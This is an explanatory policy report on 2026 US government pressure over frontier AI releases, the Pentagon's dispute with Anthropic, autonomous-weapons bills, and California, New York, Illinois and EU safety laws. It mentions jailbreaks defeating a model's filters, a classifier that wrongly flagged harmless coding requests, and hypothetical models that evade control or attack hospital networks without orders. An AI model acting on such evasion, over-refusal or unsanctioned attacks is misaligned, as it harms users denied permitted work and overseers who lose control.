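|---|---|
| New classifier | Block the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases |
| Access before release | Give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them |
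| Information sharing | Tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and let them test the fixes |
| Joint research | Set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing and research |
| Industry standard | Work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation |

It is unclear which of these the government demanded. Anthropic describes the last four as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. *Fable's Return and Fallout* treats the extra filtering as part of an agreement with the government, and reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work on protocols for security assessments. So the classifier and some cooperation on testing were probably conditions, while the computing power may have been a goodwill offer.

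The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8, and some customers complained that Fable 5 had become worse. Anthropic had already considered the original filters sufficient, and its own tests had not shown a need for the extra caution.

Early access might not have prevented the shutdown. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and then acted on a report from another source. Anthropic's promise gives officials more time with a model, but doesn't settle which test results would satisfy them or whether a favourable assessment from CAISI would bind the rest of the government.

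To address part of this problem, Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be rated on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to obtain. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria. Sacks would presumably score it much higher. With a common scale, they would at least be arguing about the same measurements, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies a recall.

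### Did later releases go through a similar review?

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the executive order set up classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before release. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. The process was voluntary, and the executive order expressly stated that it did not create any licensing or preclearance requirement.

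OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first major test of this promise. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The request had delayed the broad launch by at least 12 days.

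Google followed a similar sequence with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September but gave only to vetted cybersecurity experts, with early access for the government. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google called this early access voluntary and presented the phased release as its own safety measure. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*, the wider release would wait until Google had finished testing with US agencies and trusted partners. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), Argon became generally available on 13 October. Google might have waited those 13 days even without the government's involvement, since it had its own reasons to keep a strong hacking tool from criminals.

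What happened with other models is harder to establish. OpenAI attributed its restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in September to its own framework, and a government review that went smoothly might have left no public record. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration completed its review framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large developers had read the framework by September, but most open-source developers had not. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered.

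The administration's more public effort was a voluntary accord, signed by leading developers in late September, to police the risks of their own systems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set milestones. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones announced that day requires a company to get permission before a release.

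### Is this an approval requirement?

A government can require approval in practice without a licensing law if developers wait for its agreement and expect consequences if they don't. The GPT-5.6 launch fits this description well. Two weeks after officials had forced a competitor's model offline, OpenAI changed its launch plans at the government's request and waited for clearance. In July Kessler made the threat fairly explicit. When asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary pathway.

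The executive order's disclaimer is the best evidence that a government cannot stop such a release. An article in Just Security argued that a mandatory process would need a statute and that courts would quickly block one without it. This may be right about a formal rule, but the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 under a separate export statute, so the disclaimer did not protect Anthropic, and courts have nothing to block when a developer complies voluntarily.

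The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system, which is a fair description for the summer of 2026, at least for models with strong cyber abilities. The evidence from later months is weaker because Google's reasons for delay overlapped with the government's. It would be a clearer test if a developer released a comparable model without offering early access. If officials did nothing, the process would look voluntary.

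The arrangement is also worse for developers than an ordinary licence in one respect, because a licence applicant can usually find out what it must show. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and apply them to all developers through a temporary control category. The government could still act quickly, and developers could test their models against the published features before launch.

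### The opposite direction from the Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift limits on what Claude could do for the military, whereas the Commerce Department wanted it to keep a model from users until the model's safeguards improved. The Commerce Department's demand was stricter than Anthropic's own release conditions, so the company could obey without breaking any safety promise.

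This kind of pressure can correct a weakness in safety frameworks, since an outside body that can block a release could catch a developer judging its own safeguards too leniently. Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure, but its statement of 12 June supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Amodei had argued for a similar power in an essay earlier that month.

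The Pentagon dispute still affected how people saw the order. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Some observers suspected that officials were punishing the company again. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make punishment less likely to be the full explanation, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, but hostility isn't needed to explain that difference if Sacks is right that Anthropic had already turned down a request.

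Officials could also use a power to delay releases for purposes other than caution. The Center for American Progress worries that they might secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of approval. They could also demand looser use restrictions, and a developer losing customers every day would find it hard to refuse. There is no public evidence that the administration made such demands over GPT-5.6 or Argon, but outsiders would struggle to detect them while the framework remains secret.

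## Should a company be able to refuse its government a lawful use?

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. It is harder to say whether a company that sells to its government may forbid a lawful use. The Pentagon's supporters think elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, while Anthropic's supporters think a seller may set its own terms. Several members of Congress want to settle this by writing limits into law.

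Some of these arguments come from friend-of-court briefs, which interested outsiders file to influence the judges in a case. Anthropic counted 15 such briefs in its October petition to the D.C. Circuit, according to The Vanguard USA.

### The case for the government

President Trump made the democratic argument in February, when he accused Anthropic of forcing the Pentagon to obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". Defense Secretary Hegseth had already applied the same view to purchasing in January. He said the department would judge models on accuracy and relevance to the mission, "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", as quoted in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

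Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut the military's budget, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. If one company may forbid a lawful use it considers wrong, another company with different values may refuse to help defend a particular ally. Military policy would then depend partly on which company happened to have the best model.

This is a good reason to give elected officials the final say over what the military does. But a company that refuses to take part has a veto only if the government has no other supplier, and in February the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government's argument becomes stronger as one developer pulls further ahead of the rest. It also depends heavily on the use being lawful, and a use of a new technology may be lawful only because elected officials have not yet considered it.

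The government also argues that a supplier with strong views is a military risk. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know it will still do the job next month. Anthropic cannot control a model once it is deployed, but this did not reassure Judge Katsas, because the Pentagon would need a new model within three months and Anthropic would control how that one behaved.

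Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had a better answer: a government that distrusts a model can stop doing business with its maker. Any supplier might change its terms or go bankrupt, so a careful buyer keeps a second supplier and agrees on a notice period.

A developer trains its AI model to accept some requests and refuse others, so it has already influenced decisions that the maker of a fighter jet leaves entirely to the pilot, since a jet does not choose targets. This weakens the comparison with conventional arms makers, which seems to favour the Pentagon because a jet maker does not tell pilots which targets to attack. The developer's influence makes its power more worrying, but also gives it more responsibility for what the model does.

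In November, a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case. It was presumably the America First Policy Institute, which had already sided with the Pentagon in August. Foretek (2026) reports that the think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world. A company that issues such warnings can hardly object when its government treats its products as a security matter. But the warnings apply equally to the rival models the Pentagon bought instead, and they are a better argument for supervising these models than for removing limits on their use.

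### The case for the developer

Four technology trade associations defended a seller's freedom to choose its terms in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Many of their members sell to the Pentagon or build Claude into their own products, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The associations point out that since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercially available products wherever practicable, partly to avoid the cost of developing and testing their own. These products usually come with commercial terms, and agencies add clauses that the law requires or that standard commercial practice allows. The associations argue that procurement law does not let the Pentagon find that a supplier is a security risk because of a disagreement over such terms.

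This argument supports Anthropic's right to refuse, but not a right to keep the contract. Most commercial terms, such as a cap on damages, also interfere less with an agency's work than a ban on some kinds of surveillance, which restricts how the Pentagon collects intelligence.

Amodei's argument that frontier models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons rests on a developer's knowledge of its model rather than its rights. A developer has watched its model fail in training and testing, and may know about weaknesses that a customer would otherwise discover only in use. The best reply is that the military tests its own weapons under conditions no software company can reproduce. It can also compare the model's mistakes with those of human soldiers, and may find that the model makes fewer.

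That reply depends on the quality of the Pentagon's testing. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. Some commanders share Amodei's concern. NOTUS reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" with AI and need confidence that it will direct violence only where they intend. Katsas called Claude "unpredictable" in support of the Pentagon's concern, but that is also a reason not to let such a model choose targets alone.

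Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about whether existing law limits surveillance enough. If the law already forbids everything Anthropic fears, as the Pentagon implies, the company's limit rules out nothing the Pentagon could lawfully do. If the law leaves gaps that AI makes larger, such as the purchase of location records, the limit matters and the Pentagon's assurance is incomplete. The government can still answer that Congress should close those gaps. A contract with one developer is a poor way to close them, because an agency can run the same analysis on another company's model.

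Anthropic also says that punishing it will silence others. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The trade associations expect technology companies to reconsider whether government work is worth the risk.

Anthropic also has supporters outside the industry. Leon Panetta, who has led the CIA and the Pentagon, and other former security officials told the court that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's global advantage in AI. Catholic theologians argued that the position conforms with Church teaching, according to Foretek (2026). Within the industry, the Google employees' letter in February showed support for Anthropic's view at a rival.

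The evidence that other developers have been intimidated is weaker. By June, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified networks for all lawful purposes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*. They may have agreed out of fear, or because they had no objections. It would be much stronger evidence if a developer dropped a restriction it had publicly defended before February. Still, the government can already meet most of its legitimate needs by buying elsewhere, so it should have to give a much stronger reason for punishing a company as well.

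### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. One bill before the U.S. Congress defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a special review process for such weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the human judgment requirement has lacked a clear definition.

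The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour. The commander may have exercised enough judgment to comply by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target. Anthropic's limit would have stopped Claude from running that drone.

Because the directive concerns weapons, it does not restrict domestic surveillance. It is also a poor fit for a model that lists targets for officers to approve. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this is why the House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. The directive is also only department policy, so a developer that accepts "all lawful uses" and trusts the directive to prevent abuses is relying on a rule that its customer, the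 Pentagon, can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March, less than three weeks after Hegseth's deadline. In a press release, she said "Congress is behind" in setting limits on AI (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, 2026). Her one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, 2026), endorses rapid military adoption of AI but argues that some decisions should remain with people, however well a machine might make them. Unlike Amodei's argument, this one would still apply however reliable AI became.

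Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill goes further (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). A third bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, combines limits with an instruction to use AI as fully as practicable (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *RAIDA One Pager*, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar provisions into its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy.

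| Proposal | Weapons | Surveillance in the United States | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, March | No autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment and supervision | No mass surveillance | The defense secretary can waive the weapons limit in extraordinary circumstances |
| Gillibrand, June | No fully autonomous weapons in most cases | No AI analysis or tracking of individual US persons | Allows missile interception and other local defence; Congress could approve further weapons by vote |
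| Coons and Reed, June | Operators must be able to monitor and shut off AI systems | No mass surveillance | Human oversight scaled to the level of risk |
| Senate committee, June | Appropriate human judgment, a way to stop the system, and records of how it selected targets | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of individuals | Also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology |

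All but the Coons–Reed summary also address nuclear weapons. Slotkin and the committee would keep AI from deciding to launch or detonate one, and Gillibrand would also stop it from selecting nuclear targets. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's ban on tracking people in the United States. The Arms Control Association, however, considers the committee's surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

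The committee's version would partly address the Pentagon's fear of a supplier that cuts off service, because it gives military operators the means of stopping a weapon. It does not define "appropriate" human judgment. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that leaving the word undefined could make Slotkin's bill meaningless. He also objected that Gillibrand's bill would let an under secretary such as Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, approve AI for lethal targeting support. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considered the exceptions in both bills very strict, but conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress.

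Human control has support in both parties. Republicans on the Senate committee accepted the provisions into their draft, and Vice President JD Vance urged Air Force graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role in making decisions. In July the Republican Tom Barrett joined two Democrats in introducing a House bill on autonomous weapons (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

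None of these limits had become law by early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to get enough votes to begin debating its own. Committee leaders were still negotiating a joint text after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, so the proposals could well return, though Trump could veto them.

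A statute would settle the principle better than a contract, because it would apply to every supplier and voters could hold Congress responsible for it. If Congress banned a use, an "all lawful uses" clause would no longer cover it, and no developer would need to refuse. But a weak statute could leave a cautious developer worse off. The Pentagon could say that Congress had considered the use and chosen to allow it, which would make the developer's stricter policy look more like defiance. Neither Slotkin's summary nor Gillibrand's mentions any protection for a supplier that insists on stricter limits than the law requires.

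### Do these arguments apply to an unsafe model?

When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, it objected mainly to the customer's purpose. A developer that holds back a model because attackers can get past its filters is warning that the model may cause harm even if the customer's purpose is good.

Elected officials have less claim to overrule such a warning, because being elected gives them no knowledge of whether a filter works. They can still claim the right to decide how much risk to accept. Governments already make that choice when they send soldiers into battle with equipment that sometimes fails, and nobody elected the developer to make it for the public. An official could accept every test result and still conclude that the country needs the model immediately. This argument is most persuasive when the people in danger have agreed to face it. It is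 weaker for a model that might break into hospital networks without orders, because the patients it would endanger have not agreed to the risk, and some of them live in other countries.

The fear that a supplier will withdraw a model during a crisis hardly applies to one that nobody has used yet, but Katsas's concern about the next model does apply. If a release condition delays a successor by six months, the military may face an enemy with something better. That is a real drawback of caution, but it does not make the developer a saboteur. The comparison with arms makers also favours the developer here, because nobody accuses a missile maker of setting the rules of engagement when it finds a faulty guidance unit and stops shipping it.

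Reliability matters in both kinds of refusal. Better test results could remove the reason for Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. The Coons–Reed bill similarly requires human oversight "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Anthropic could turn its weapons limit into something close to a release condition by publishing a test and a pass mark. It could not do the same for surveillance, because a more accurate model might collect fewer Americans' messages by accident but would also be better at tracking Americans deliberately.

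Officials may suspect a developer of presenting a moral objection as a technical one. They can check whether the developer withholds the model from everyone or only from the military, and whether independent testers find the same fault. The Pentagon may eventually be able to do some of this testing itself. The Institute for Law & AI notes that last year's defence act requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses.

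Punishing a refusal could do even more damage when the refusal concerns safety. Anyone can judge a company's public objection to surveillance, but the developer may be the only one who knows that its model failed a test. If admitting the failure could lose it government business, it has a reason to test less thoroughly or describe the results more favourably. Gillibrand's bill would require developers of frontier models with Pentagon contracts to report stolen model weights within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. This would make problems harder to hide, but her summary of the bill mentions no right for a developer that reports a problem to withhold the model.

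## Which laws make safety frameworks binding?

California requires the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and Illinois a year later. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and a developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes and explains the change. The European Union goes further, because its regulator can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. But the EU exempts military uses, and some federal contracts override California's law. The laws are therefore weakest when a defence ministry asks a developer to drop a release condition.

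### California's duty to comply

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

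The framework has to describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and applies safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and can do so in a system card.

The law sets no minimum for what a developer must promise in its framework. Suppose developer A commits not to release a model until a red team fails to get past its filters, while developer B commits only to take red-team results into account. If both then release models whose filters the red team has defeated, A has broken the law, but B may well have complied. This gives developers a reason to promise less.

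A can also change its promise before the release. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a "material modification" of its framework, with a justification. If A removed the condition on 1 March and released the model on 2 March, it could wait until 31 March to publish the change and its reasons. The state's attorney general could argue that the old framework applied until A published the new one, since the law requires a developer to publish the framework it follows. The law is unclear on this point, but A could avoid the dispute by publishing the change on 1 March.

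SB 53 may not cover some release conditions. It defines a framework as a developer's protocols for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal gang that directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's network would be supervising it. The attorney general might therefore be unable to enforce a release condition that concerned only misuse by human hackers, although such misuse was one of the main dangers that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

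Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a developer for violating its safety framework, for up to $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties takes in about $1.4 million a day. A court might find several violations in one release, but the law does not count each day as a separate violation. For a developer deciding whether to wait a month for better safeguards, the fine is small compared with the revenue at stake, though the publicity might hurt more.

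The law is better at exposing secret breaches, so a developer that wants to drop a condition is safer doing it openly. Employees who assess or manage serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate. A developer may not make materially misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

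### What New York removed and Illinois added

New York's RAISE Act would originally have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The developer would still have judged its own model, but once it found such a risk, it could not have escaped the ban by rewriting its framework.

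New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text omits the ban. Lawmakers had already removed a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

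The remaining provisions of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follow California's law. They include the same size thresholds, the same duty to comply and the same 30-day deadline for explaining a change. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The Act also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

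In New York, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its test results, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office that receives the statement has no power to reject a model because it is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence.

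Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the yearly independent audits as the notable difference from the other two laws. The audit and framework duties take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May would add outside verification in New York too (New York State Senate, 2026).

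An auditor can examine records the public never sees, such as those showing whether a red team's results reached the executives who approved a release. But if a developer broke its framework by releasing a model in February and the auditor reported in December, customers would have had the model for ten months. A compliance audit also can't find a violation of a condition that the developer deleted from its framework before the release.

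### Europe's rule on acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. The European Commission describes the code as "a voluntary tool", but developers that don't sign it must still satisfy the Act by other means.

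The code comes closer to a general release condition than any of the state laws do. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it commits signatories to develop, release or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

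To make this decision, a developer first divides each risk into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It must justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It must then apply a safety margin in case testers missed some of the model's abilities or attackers get around the safeguards.

For example, a developer might require stronger safeguards once a model succeeds in half its attempts to break into a test network. If the developer has set a margin of ten percentage points, a new model that succeeds in 45% of attempts falls within that margin, and the developer must treat it as having crossed the threshold. These numbers are invented, and each developer would choose its own. A developer could choose a lenient threshold, but it would have to defend that choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission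 that supervises these models.

The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim report. A model can therefore reach customers before the regulator has seen all the evidence.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to reduce the risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give a developer a strong reason to take its own assessment seriously, but the Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release.

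CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, considers the code's minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. The comparison with the state laws supports this.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
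| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| What they must disclose | Framework, reasons for changes, and a report with each model | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Framework, model reports and audit results | Under the code, framework and model reports to the AI Office |
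| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly audit | Signatories commit to do so |
| Can anyone stop a release? | No | Not on safety grounds | No approval step; audits are yearly | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
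| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with the financial services department | State authorities; incident reports go to the Attorney General and the emergency agency | European Commission |

### The exemptions for governments

Two provisions of SB 53 limit its force when the customer is the US government. The first excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. A safety framework therefore would not have to address the risk of the military using a model in a lawful strike that kills more than 50 people.

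This exclusion probably doesn't cover accidents. If a model attacked a hospital against its operators' orders, the government could hardly call the attack its own lawful activity. A release condition meant to prevent a loss of control should therefore remain enforceable even when the model is supplied to the military. However, the government could argue that the exclusion covers any risk from a lawful military programme.

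Under the second provision, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a US government body and a frontier developer. An "all lawful uses" clause would not create a strict conflict, because it lets the government use a model in certain ways but doesn't oblige the developer to supply a model that has failed its tests. The developer could honour both the clause and its framework.

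If a contract required the developer to deliver a particular model without its filters, and its framework prohibited this, the duty to follow the framework would appear not to apply. The attorney general might reply that the contract and the duty did not strictly conflict, because the developer could have amended its framework and then performed the contract. Either way, the developer could deliver the model, and the dispute would only be about whether it had to announce and justify the change first.

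The provision is also narrow because it covers only contracts between the government and the developer. It would not cover a contract between the Pentagon and Palantir, through which the Pentagon first used Claude. But an agency and a willing developer could sign a direct contract that required the developer to break its framework. If the contract were classified, the attorney general might never learn that the duty no longer applied.

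New York's law has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity but no clause about federal contracts, which gives it a better chance of holding a developer to its framework. The federal government could still argue that the Constitution prevents a state from obstructing federal purchases, so a New York case might become a long dispute about state and federal power.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer sells one system to both hospitals and an army, the Act still covers the civilian sales, but it exempts a version built only for the army. It is less clear how the exemption applies to general-purpose models, because its wording refers to AI systems and the Act has separate rules for models. A model supplied only to the Pentagon would normally fall outside the Act anyway,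 because nobody would have placed it on the European market.

The code requires a signatory's framework to describe whether, and by what process, governments influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model. Its report on each model must also disclose whether outside input affected the decision about that model. A signatory can redact the model report when national security law requires it. The code makes no such exception for the framework, which signatories must give to the AI Office unredacted. A government might therefore be able to hide a particular request, but the developer would still have to disclose any process it had for taking such requests into account.

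### A release condition dropped for a defence ministry

Suppose an American developer's framework prohibits supplying a new model to anyone until tests show that it won't attack computer systems without orders. The model fails the tests, but a defence ministry wants it immediately and the developer is willing to supply it. None of the four laws would require the developer to refuse.

To deliver the model lawfully in California, the developer would have to amend its framework first, and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The delivery would count as a deployment, because SB 53 covers giving a model to any outside party for use. By the time of delivery, the developer would also have to publish a report on the model that summarized its risk assessments. It could redact details to protect US national security, but would have to say what kind of information it had removed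 and why, as far as secrecy allowed.

If the developer left its framework unchanged and delivered the model anyway, California could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A Pentagon contract requiring the delivery might provide a defence, but a contract with a foreign ministry would not, because the exemption covers only US federal bodies.

The same steps would satisfy New York's law if the model was developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer that broke its framework could not rely on an exemption for federal contracts, and would face a penalty of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. Illinois's framework rules would not bind the developer before 2028. After that, an auditor could report a breach, but there would be no breach if the developer had amended the framework in time.

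The result in Europe would depend on how the developer arranged the deal. If it supplied a separate version to a European ministry for military use alone, the exemption would probably apply. If it supplied only the Pentagon, the model would not enter the European market. But if it weakened a framework that also covered its civilian products in Europe, the code would require it to explain how and why in a changelog, and to send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days of adopting it. The civilian version would still have to pass the acceptable-risk test.

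The developer would therefore find it easiest to write a permanent exception for government customers into its framework. It could publish the exception, give national security as the reason, and then meet a ministry's requests without breaking the framework. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for every customer, with a narrow procedure for emergencies.

### Enforcement so far

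The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex was California's first prominent test of the duty to comply, barely a month after SB 53 took effect. It also exposed a weakness in the law, because the attorney general would have to establish what an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework required before he could prove that the company had broken it. His office would not say whether it was investigating.

xAI revised its framework to drop its limit on lying and published no explanation. SB 53 requires a justification for any material modification. To enforce this, the attorney general would have to show that the change was material and that the limit was part of the company's plan for catastrophic risks. If he could show both, the case would be simpler than OpenAI's, because nobody would have to interpret a disputed safeguard.

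New York and Illinois cannot enforce their framework rules yet, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. A more important early test may come when a developer tells the AI Office that a government influenced a release. The code requires developers to disclose this but does not specify what the AI Office should do with the information.

### Washington's attempts to replace the state laws

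Congress has tried several times to pre-empt, or displace, state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed.

In December 2025 President Trump tried another approach, an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

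That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

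Supporters of preemption want to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", in the words of Representative Erin Houchin, quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that state lawmakers had been a backstop while Congress stalled. The patchwork argument is weak for frontier safety laws. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states.

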